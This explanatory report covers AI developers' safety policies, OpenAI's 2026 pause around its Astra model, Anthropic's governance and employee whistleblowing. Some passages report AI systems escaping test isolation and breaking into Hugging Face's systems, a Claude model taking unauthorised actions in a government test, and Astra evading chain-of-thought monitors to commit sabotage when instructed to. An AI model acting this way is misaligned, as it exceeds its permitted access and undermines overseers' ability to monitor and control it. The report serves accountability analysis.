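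Cost explains the decision better than ambiguity does. In May 2025 Anthropic faced the same uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 and applied the safeguards anyway. The ambiguity did hurt its hopes of persuading governments and competitors to act, since it could not show them clear evidence of danger. But Anthropic wrote that while it had introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, the next levels might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". It could have formally kept its promise by defining those levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it said it had rejected that option because it would defeat the purpose of the policy.

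### Had Anthropic ever made a binding promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the rule, but argued that the company had still broken promises that people had relied on. He concluded that Anthropic now made no commitments, "only statements of intent". Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, Elster's image from Ulysses. Some had told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the weights from state-backed hackers. Habryka argued that Anthropic gained from this impression because it made working there more acceptable to people worried about AI. He also said that nobody can find out which firm commitments work best by making them and then replacing them.

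Most of the critics did not think Anthropic's promise to pause was reason enough to do so. Habryka thought the old policy was so unworkable that Anthropic should never have published it and was right to drop it. But he thought a company that breaks a promise, even for good reasons, should lose some trust, because otherwise it risks nothing by making another.

Anthropic's defenders replied that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that developers don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, said that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. He added that the new commitments still had force because they brought more openness that outsiders could verify.

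Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later saw it more positively. As they saw it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and later used the exception. The exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. They preferred an open withdrawal to either. But they thought the withdrawal made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a worrying paragraph in a risk report will never attract as much attention as a broken promise to pause.

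Anthropic's commitment seems to have influenced the company while compliance was manageable. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build its classifiers, and outsiders can see that the classifiers exist. Critics therefore go a little too far when they say it never made a real commitment. Nobody outside the company knows whether the commitment would have held if compliance had become harder, because Anthropic withdrew it before finding out. The critics are right that this makes any similar promise less credible, including the ones that replaced it.

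The removal is the easiest of these decisions to check. The old and new texts are public, and Anthropic explained the change openly, although Zhu found that it left many of the revision's other changes unannounced. Outsiders can't tell how close the old rule had come to requiring a pause. Anthropic said its models had "clearly approached" some thresholds and that it was acting before it reached the higher levels. An estimate from January 2026 of when the next model would cross a threshold, and whether its safeguards would be ready, would show whether the company was avoiding an immediate pause or a distant one.

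### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI kept its promise to halt, and in August 2026 it became the first developer to have such a promise tested by a specific model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models that reach the High level, and also during development for models that reach the Critical level. A model can reach the Critical level for hacking by exploiting unknown flaws without human guidance, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected systems when given only a general goal.

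For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI did not define that standard. It wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet figured out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

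In another passage, OpenAI required "additional safeguards" during development for models that had reached the Critical level or that it forecast would reach it. This passage does not mention a halt, so OpenAI had two different instructions for a model that it thought might be Critical.

### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

The first pause followed a security incident. During internal hacking tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests and had not told them to target Hugging Face, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the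 internet. It then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could restart.

Astra, an unreleased model, was not involved. But on 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for hacking. It described what followed in three more posts:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced |
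|---|---|
| 7 August | It was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. |
| 18 August | It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold. |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold. The large run had restarted on 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. |
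| 3 September | It was releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for success. It can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward, which is one reason OpenAI concentrated on it.

Other work continued throughout. OpenAI said in its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it was still running smaller training runs and evaluations to study how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Some Astra training already met the new requirements and went ahead, while a significant number of other jobs had to wait. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as slowing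 some work but not stopping.

The safeguards used substantial computing power and could interrupt work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the monitors flagged a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

### Was it a halt?

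OpenAI kept training and testing Astra under tighter controls, so it did not "halt further development" in the ordinary sense. Whether it broke its rule depends on when the rule applied.

If the duty to halt began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, the partial pause did not satisfy it. OpenAI could reply that the duty begins only once a model has reached that level, and that it did not decide Astra had done so until 1 September. That day, it also announced that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. On this reading, the rule never required OpenAI to stop. Any developer could avoid a halt by waiting until its safeguards were ready before declaring a model Critical.

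The word "specified" creates another loophole, because a company can specify a standard by writing it down, well before it has built anything. In its 7 August post, OpenAI listed isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption of the weights, and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. If that list counted as the standard, the duty to halt ended the same day it began.

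Reporters also understood the obligation differently. Fortune wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing the model's development, whereas Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the requirement as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. The 2023 framework would not have resolved the disagreement. It based the limit on further development on a model's score after safeguards, so whether development could continue would have depended on how well OpenAI thought its safeguards worked.

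One sensible argument against a complete halt is that staff need to run a model to learn whether it respects security limits, and to train it further if it doesn't. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the secure environments first, which fits this argument. A rule that allowed only such work to continue would have been stricter in practice than the one OpenAI wrote, because outsiders could have asked whether each job qualified. OpenAI did not "halt further development" in the most natural sense of the phrase, but it can reasonably say that the rule as written did not require it to.

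The dates also make it unclear whether the threshold caused the pause. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident, which it had disclosed in July, but gave no start or end date. The pause could have been largely over by 7 August, in which case the incident, rather than the threshold, would have caused it. On 18 August, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both. The order matters because a halting threshold is meant to make a company stop before an accident happens, rather than in response to one.

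### The evidence behind the release

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. Some of the evidence that Astra was Critical should eventually be easy to confirm. During one test, the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether the flaws were real. OpenAI also wrote that, in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

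The evidence that the safeguards were good enough is more mixed. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. Outsiders can test the refusals now that Astra is public. But the Critical rule is mainly about the danger inside OpenAI's research systems, and outsiders can't repeat the tests of how Astra behaves there.

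One of OpenAI's main safeguards is a set of monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without detection. OpenAI said this came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. Those are fair points, but OpenAI still released its first Critical model while this safeguard was getting weaker.

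The decision also depended on the judgement of OpenAI's own staff. The Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Outsiders have little evidence of the pause beyond OpenAI's own statements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release, which supports the company's account of its intentions. At the Black Hat security conference in early August, an OpenAI employee said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Neither statement shows which training runs stopped or for how long. OpenAI could let an outside reviewer check this in a dated log of its computing jobs without publishing the log.

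### The restarted run and the missing framework

The large run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so restarting it on 28 August was a separate decision from releasing Astra. OpenAI said it restarted the run once it had put new safety and security requirements in place. A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. Its ideal was a "safety case", a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If OpenAI wrote a document like this before 28 August, publishing even a redacted version would show what it had required of itself.

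OpenAI paused training of its strongest models again in September, after a configuration error let a research model reach the internet to a limited extent, according to a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The trigger this time was plainly an incident, not a threshold. The pause may have included the run that had restarted in August. On 23 October OpenAI announced that training had resumed after it tightened security and barred internet access, according to another Reuters report, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

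OpenAI had expected to update its framework before a model reached the Critical level, but it did not. It had begun rewriting the framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but judged Astra against the old definition. On 28 September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

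This delay makes OpenAI's conduct harder to judge. The company published a good deal about its new controls in separate posts, and some of these controls look stricter than anything in the 2025 framework. But OpenAI can change controls described in a post without revising its framework. When the next Critical model arrives, outsiders will need to know which of these controls OpenAI has promised to keep.

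### Anthropic's unannounced pause

Anthropic also paused some training in the summer of 2026, although its policy no longer contained a general promise to do so. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause came after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

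Outsiders learned of the pause only when Anthropic chose to disclose it. On 19 August, Axios had reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause may have been under way or already over by then. If a company can stop training for weeks without outsiders noticing, they would be no more likely to notice if it failed to stop when it had promised to.

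The pause is still evidence in Anthropic's favour. It weakens the prediction that a company without a binding promise will never stop, and Anthropic seems to have paused for at least as long as OpenAI, which did have a rule about halting. It is weaker evidence that developers stop when they reach their thresholds, because both companies acted after their models had caused trouble. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

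Mowshowitz had written in his criticism of version 3.0 that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. To apply that test to the summer's pause, he would need to know which training runs stopped, when they stopped, and how long the pause delayed the next model.

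## Who inside a developer can object, and who must listen?

The staff who run a developer's computing clusters know which training runs stopped and for how long. Testers know how hard they tried to draw out a model's abilities, and security engineers know who can copy its weights. These people can see the company starting to fall short of a commitment months before a risk report or revised framework comes out, often while there is still time to correct the problem.

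Research on corporate fraud shows that insiders can help expose wrongdoing, but that speaking up can damage their careers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, quitting under duress or having very different duties afterwards. Erosion of a safety commitment is harder to report than fraud because it may break no law. An employee who sees one weak test also may not know whether colleagues made up for it elsewhere.

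### What a dissent channel needs

A dissent channel gives staff a formal way to object to a decision and a right to an answer. Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday, but a tester believes the model appeared harmless in hacking tests only because the team gave it poor tools. To make the case, the tester needs the test transcripts and the summary that the executives will read.

The tester also needs protection from dismissal and from subtler reprisals. A manager can end the objection by moving the tester to another project or withdrawing their access to the transcripts.

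An objection should go to someone who did not choose the tests or approve the release but can delay it. That person should have to reply before the release or postpone it. The company should keep the objection and the reply with its record of the decision. A director could then count a year's objections and see how many changed a decision and whether the same concern kept coming up.

### Reporting a breach at Anthropic and OpenAI

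In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that staff could report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose between recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If a report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promised to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including those the company could not substantiate.

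Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid people from criticising a company) to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

These rules would give the tester some protection and leave a record, but they set no deadline and do not require anyone to answer the person who reported. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves releases and interprets the policy, so an employee who reports to that officer may be complaining about a decision to the person who made it.

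The channel also covers only non-compliance, so an employee who thinks a decision is reckless but accepts that the policy allows it has no breach to report. Loosening the policy therefore reduces what staff can report. When Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, for example, it removed one of the grounds for filing a report.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework is slightly broader, because it lets employees raise concerns about how the company carries out the framework as well as about violations. Employees do this under the Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI published in 2024. Publishing such a policy lets outsiders, including prospective employees, check who receives complaints and what protection the company offers. In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, of the companies it graded, had published its full whistleblowing policy.

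### Internal audit

A complaints channel works only if somebody complains, whereas internal auditors look for problems themselves. These employees check whether a company's controls work, and they normally report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. At an AI developer, they could pick ten internal uses of a new model at random and compare the logs with the safeguards the company said it was applying.

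Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warned that senior managers can gain undue influence over an audit team, and that auditors may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad test.

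Anthropic promised in version 3.0 to review its implementation of the policy "regularly", but did not specify how often, who would do the work or whether the board would see the results. Its stock market listing also doesn't require it to have an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one, but Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, which proposed a similar rule in 2013 and then withdrew it.

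### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees manage the trust for that purpose and not for any particular group of beneficiaries. When former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no equity in the company.

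The trust's main power is over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, explains that the trust can elect and remove a majority of directors but has no vote on other shareholder matters. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that this majority is four of the seven seats, although one of the four has an extra approval requirement. Shareholders elect the other three directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of that vote, so they can normally choose all three.

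Choosing directors is a slow way to object to a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that Anthropic explicitly denied the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought a release was reckless could advise the company against it, but would otherwise have to persuade either the directors to stop it or the other trustees to replace the directors.

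A vacant board seat can weaken even this power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, one of the shareholders' three, could break a tie under the charter then in force, so the shareholders' directors would have prevailed if the two groups had disagreed about a release.

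The trust sees risk reports only after executives have approved them, and its approval is required only for those that rely heavily on marginal risk. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it can trigger an outside review by finding that Anthropic removed too much from a report's public version, but only if the report covers models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic must consult the trust before changing the policy but does not need its consent. So when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, the trust could have stopped it only through the directors it had chosen.

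It also gets advance notice of some major corporate actions. As loops explained, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The trustees choose their own successors for renewable one-year terms, but must first notify the board's nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, noted that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. The notice gives management a chance to comment on the people who will oversee it, but not to veto them.

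*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees then serving: Bernanke, the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with this background could judge whether executives had followed a procedure, but would probably need expert help to judge whether a test was any good.

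Before the share sale, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out. Mowshowitz reads the new structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That would protect the company from trustees who behave badly, but it would also let the people the trust oversees remove its restraints. If the founders do need employees' votes, staff would have the unusual power to protect the trust by collectively withholding them.

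A director who does object will also have trouble proving the point. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026).

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI gives its safety body more direct power. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds the models. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general announced these terms in October 2025, when she agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring.

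The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

| Question | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation and its committee |
|---|---|---|
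| What can it see? | Risk reports, staff comments and executives' decisions, after approval; notice of some major actions | The safety information that the company's directors receive |
| What can it block? | A risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The release of a model |
| What can it order? | An outside review, in limited cases | Safety measures |
| Whom can it appoint? | Four of seven directors | All the company's directors |
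| Who can change its powers? | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | OpenAI, which must give Delaware's attorney general notice of significant governance changes |

The committee has more formal power than the trust, because it can object to a particular model without replacing anyone. But it is less separate from the company. When OpenAI restructured, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two directors would serve only on the foundation's board.

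The terms mention halting releases but not halting training or internal use. The committee might be able to stop those by requiring safety measures, but OpenAI could dispute its authority to do so. The gap matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests.

OpenAI's history also shows that a board with the power to make a decision may be unable to uphold it. On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The directors had given the staff little explanation, so the episode does not show that employees would always side with management. But a trustee or committee chair who halts a major release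 will need to persuade the developer's employees.

### Legal protection outside the company

An employee who gets no answer inside the company may decide to tell a regulator. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish certain employees for reporting to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk.

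The law also partly makes up for what the companies' own reporting channels lack. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

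SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer might qualify, but a salesperson who saw a worrying email probably would not. Contractors do not qualify either, although tens of thousands of them used the platforms where Anthropic's biological filters were off.

An employee's protection can also depend on what they report. Because Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, a breach of its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy might not violate the act. To be protected, an employee who reported such a breach might then have to show a substantial danger, which is much harder than showing that the company missed a deadline. Other California law protects employees who report violations of state or federal law, but it doesn't cover reports of a broken voluntary promise.

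SB 53 also does not list independent evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. That gap could matter in cases such as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) linked the dismissals to the researchers' contact with evaluators, while OpenAI attributed them to mishandled information.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and protect reports about security flaws and a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the conduct is legal. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue, and an employment contract could not waive these rights.

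When Anthropic's shares began trading, its employees also gained the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars public companies from retaliating against staff who report suspected securities fraud. If Anthropic told investors that it followed a safety procedure and an employee knew that it did not, the employee might be able to report this as a misleading statement to investors rather than as a broken safety promise. This would work only if the statement mattered to investors.

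### Diplomats, nuclear engineers and the space shuttle

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could challenge policy without going through their superiors. Messages go to the department's policy planning staff, who pass them to its most senior officials. The rules forbid reprisals and call for an acknowledgement within two working days and a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.

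Diplomats sent 123 messages through the US State Department's Dissent Channel in its first four decades, or about three a year. No public count shows how many changed a policy, and several of the best-known did not. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dacca, and his colleagues protested against their government's silence over mass killings by the Pakistani army. President Nixon kept supporting Pakistan, and Blood lost his post.

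In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse and urged a faster evacuation. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, later said he had read the message and replied. Kabul fell about a month after the warning. Officials had already begun planning some evacuation flights, so the warning's effect is hard to judge. The case shows that a channel can deliver an accurate warning to the right person with little time left to act on it.

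The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adds a fresh technical review. An employee who disagrees with a decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel then examines the evidence and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The panel includes someone from a list the employee proposes. The employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff, and the commission can publish the file if the employee agrees.

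The process seems to handle only a few cases a year. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal. The file became public, so other engineers could read his argument and the panel's reply.

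Joram Hopenfeld, another engineer at the commission, had more success but waited far longer. In the early 1990s he warned about cracked tubes in steam generators, which can let radioactive material escape. An expert advisory group reviewed his case and reported in 2001 that several of his concerns deserved further investigation, and the commission added them to its research plans. A decision that took a decade would be useless at an AI developer that releases several models a year.

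NASA gave some engineers formal authority over technical standards, which goes further than a right to object. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after foam damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The accident investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them, with funding separate from the shuttle programme's. NASA set one up and then reorganised it in 2006.

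NASA has no public tally of how often these engineers prevailed, but two launches show how the system worked. Before a flight in July 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded that they opposed launching because more foam might break off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight landed safely. In February 2009, after a review of almost 14 hours, NASA postponed another launch because engineers were not satisfied that a set of valves was safe. The shuttle flew in March, after more tests.

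Griffin overruled his engineers in 2006, but unlike the managers in the *Challenger* case, he knew that they objected and why. An AI developer could copy this by requiring its chief executive to sign a written reply to any senior safety specialist who opposes a release. NASA's engineers also had detailed requirements for the hardware, an advantage that AI testers lack. If a developer has not defined how much risk is acceptable, its specialists have much less to enforce.

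### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A company might try to avoid these difficulties by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the preferred decision. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested this in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups with a member who sincerely disagreed with the majority produced more and better solutions than groups with a member told to disagree. The assigned critics did worse even when the group knew they really held the view they were arguing.

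One explanation is that people can treat an assigned critic's arguments as a performance. A sincere dissenter accepts the discomfort of disagreeing, so colleagues have reason to wonder whether they missed something. In a related experiment, Nemeth and her colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

Assigned critics can still be better than none. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) asked groups of managers and other employees to make a business decision and then choose further articles to read. Groups tended to pick articles that supported their initial decision. A devil's advocate reduced this tendency, though genuine disagreement reduced it more. In a 1990 review of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that groups did better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice that nobody challenged.

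These experiments used short discussions in which nobody risked a career, so they provide little evidence about how long a real dissenter would keep objecting. They do suggest that a developer should protect employees who already disagree before it appoints others to argue the opposing side.

### How objections disappear

A developer may have few sincere dissenters to protect. People who think nobody should build more powerful models rarely apply to a company that builds them. Employees may worry a great deal about safety, but most have accepted the argument that it is better for their employer to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. They are therefore more likely to object to a particular test than to the decision to keep building more powerful models.

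Employees who own equity can lose money by objecting. An employee with 10,000 Anthropic shares held $830,000 of stock at the offer price of $83. If news of a long pause cut the price by 10%, that employee would lose $83,000. According to Lichtenberg, each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. At OpenAI, Altman's removal in 2023 put at risk a planned share sale that staff were waiting for, which valued the company at about $86 billion. This gave staff a financial reason to support him, though many may have had other reasons.

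Some dissenters leave. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the people who care most about quality leave an organisation, it loses those most likely to press for improvement. Their departure can also make the remaining staff look more united than they are. If 20 of 100 employees oppose the company's approach to safety and half of them resign, support among staff rises from 80% to 89%, although nobody has changed their mind.

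Other dissenters stay but become ineffective. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House and the State Department, described this in a 1968 article in *The Atlantic* about the Vietnam War. Officials with doubts kept quiet to keep enough influence to object to something more important later. George Ball, a senior diplomat who did argue against the war, became the government's official devil's advocate. His colleagues listened politely and felt that they had considered the other side, while the war kept expanding.

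A developer could reveal this pattern by publishing how many objections it received each year, how long it took to answer them and how many changed a decision. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals of employee reports made under SB 53, but these will not cover ordinary disagreements inside a company. A low number of objections could mean that staff have few concerns or that they have stopped expecting an answer. An anonymous survey could help distinguish between these explanations by asking employees whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves during the past year, and why.

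## What happened when employees said safety was being neglected?

Since 2024, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have taken safety concerns to executives, directors, journalists and lawmakers. Some of their warnings turned out to be right, but outsiders could rarely tell at the time. In the public cases, OpenAI acted fastest after documents reached the press or its models caused harm. Private complaints seem to have achieved less, although outsiders would seldom hear of a complaint that a company quietly resolved.

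### OpenAI's departures and exit contracts in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had written a memo about OpenAI's weak protection against spies and shared it with board members after a serious security incident. By his account, the company reprimanded him for going to the board, then dismissed him over a document he had sent to outside researchers for comment. He said the document contained nothing sensitive. OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. The public saw neither the memo nor the document, so it could not judge whose account was right.

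When Jan Leike left the Superalignment team in May, he publicly complained that the team was short of compute and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied in a post that appears in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. He thanked Leike and described the company's overall strategy, but did not address the complaint about compute. Later that month OpenAI created a board committee to evaluate its safeguards over 90 days (The Irish Times, 2024). Altman sat on the committee until September.

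OpenAI backed down much faster over its exit contracts. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign a contract promising never to criticise it or mention that the contract existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

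Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such terms. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI was releasing former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. The complaint succeeded quickly partly because anyone could read the contract.

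On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws did little to help them, because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct and few laws yet covered the risks that worried them. In a passage that The Verge Today quoted, some wrote that they "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". Six of the thirteen withheld their names.

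They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies to protect people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline. The five senators who asked about its compute pledge that summer also asked about retaliation. OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers, and the senators asked in their letter, from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, whether OpenAI followed the same practices itself.

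Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had left by August. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. He suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was not ready for what it was building, but said he could not speak for all of them.

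### The emails before the Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. They worried that the newest models were being tested without proper monitoring. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

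Times reporters saw the messages, which makes this much stronger evidence than a memory of having warned someone. But the public has not seen them, so outsiders don't know exactly what the employees asked for or how closely they foresaw the breach. According to 杨's Chinese-language report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company took every report seriously, had channels for raising concerns and recognised that it needed to improve faster. The reply did not explain why the executives had put the schedule first.

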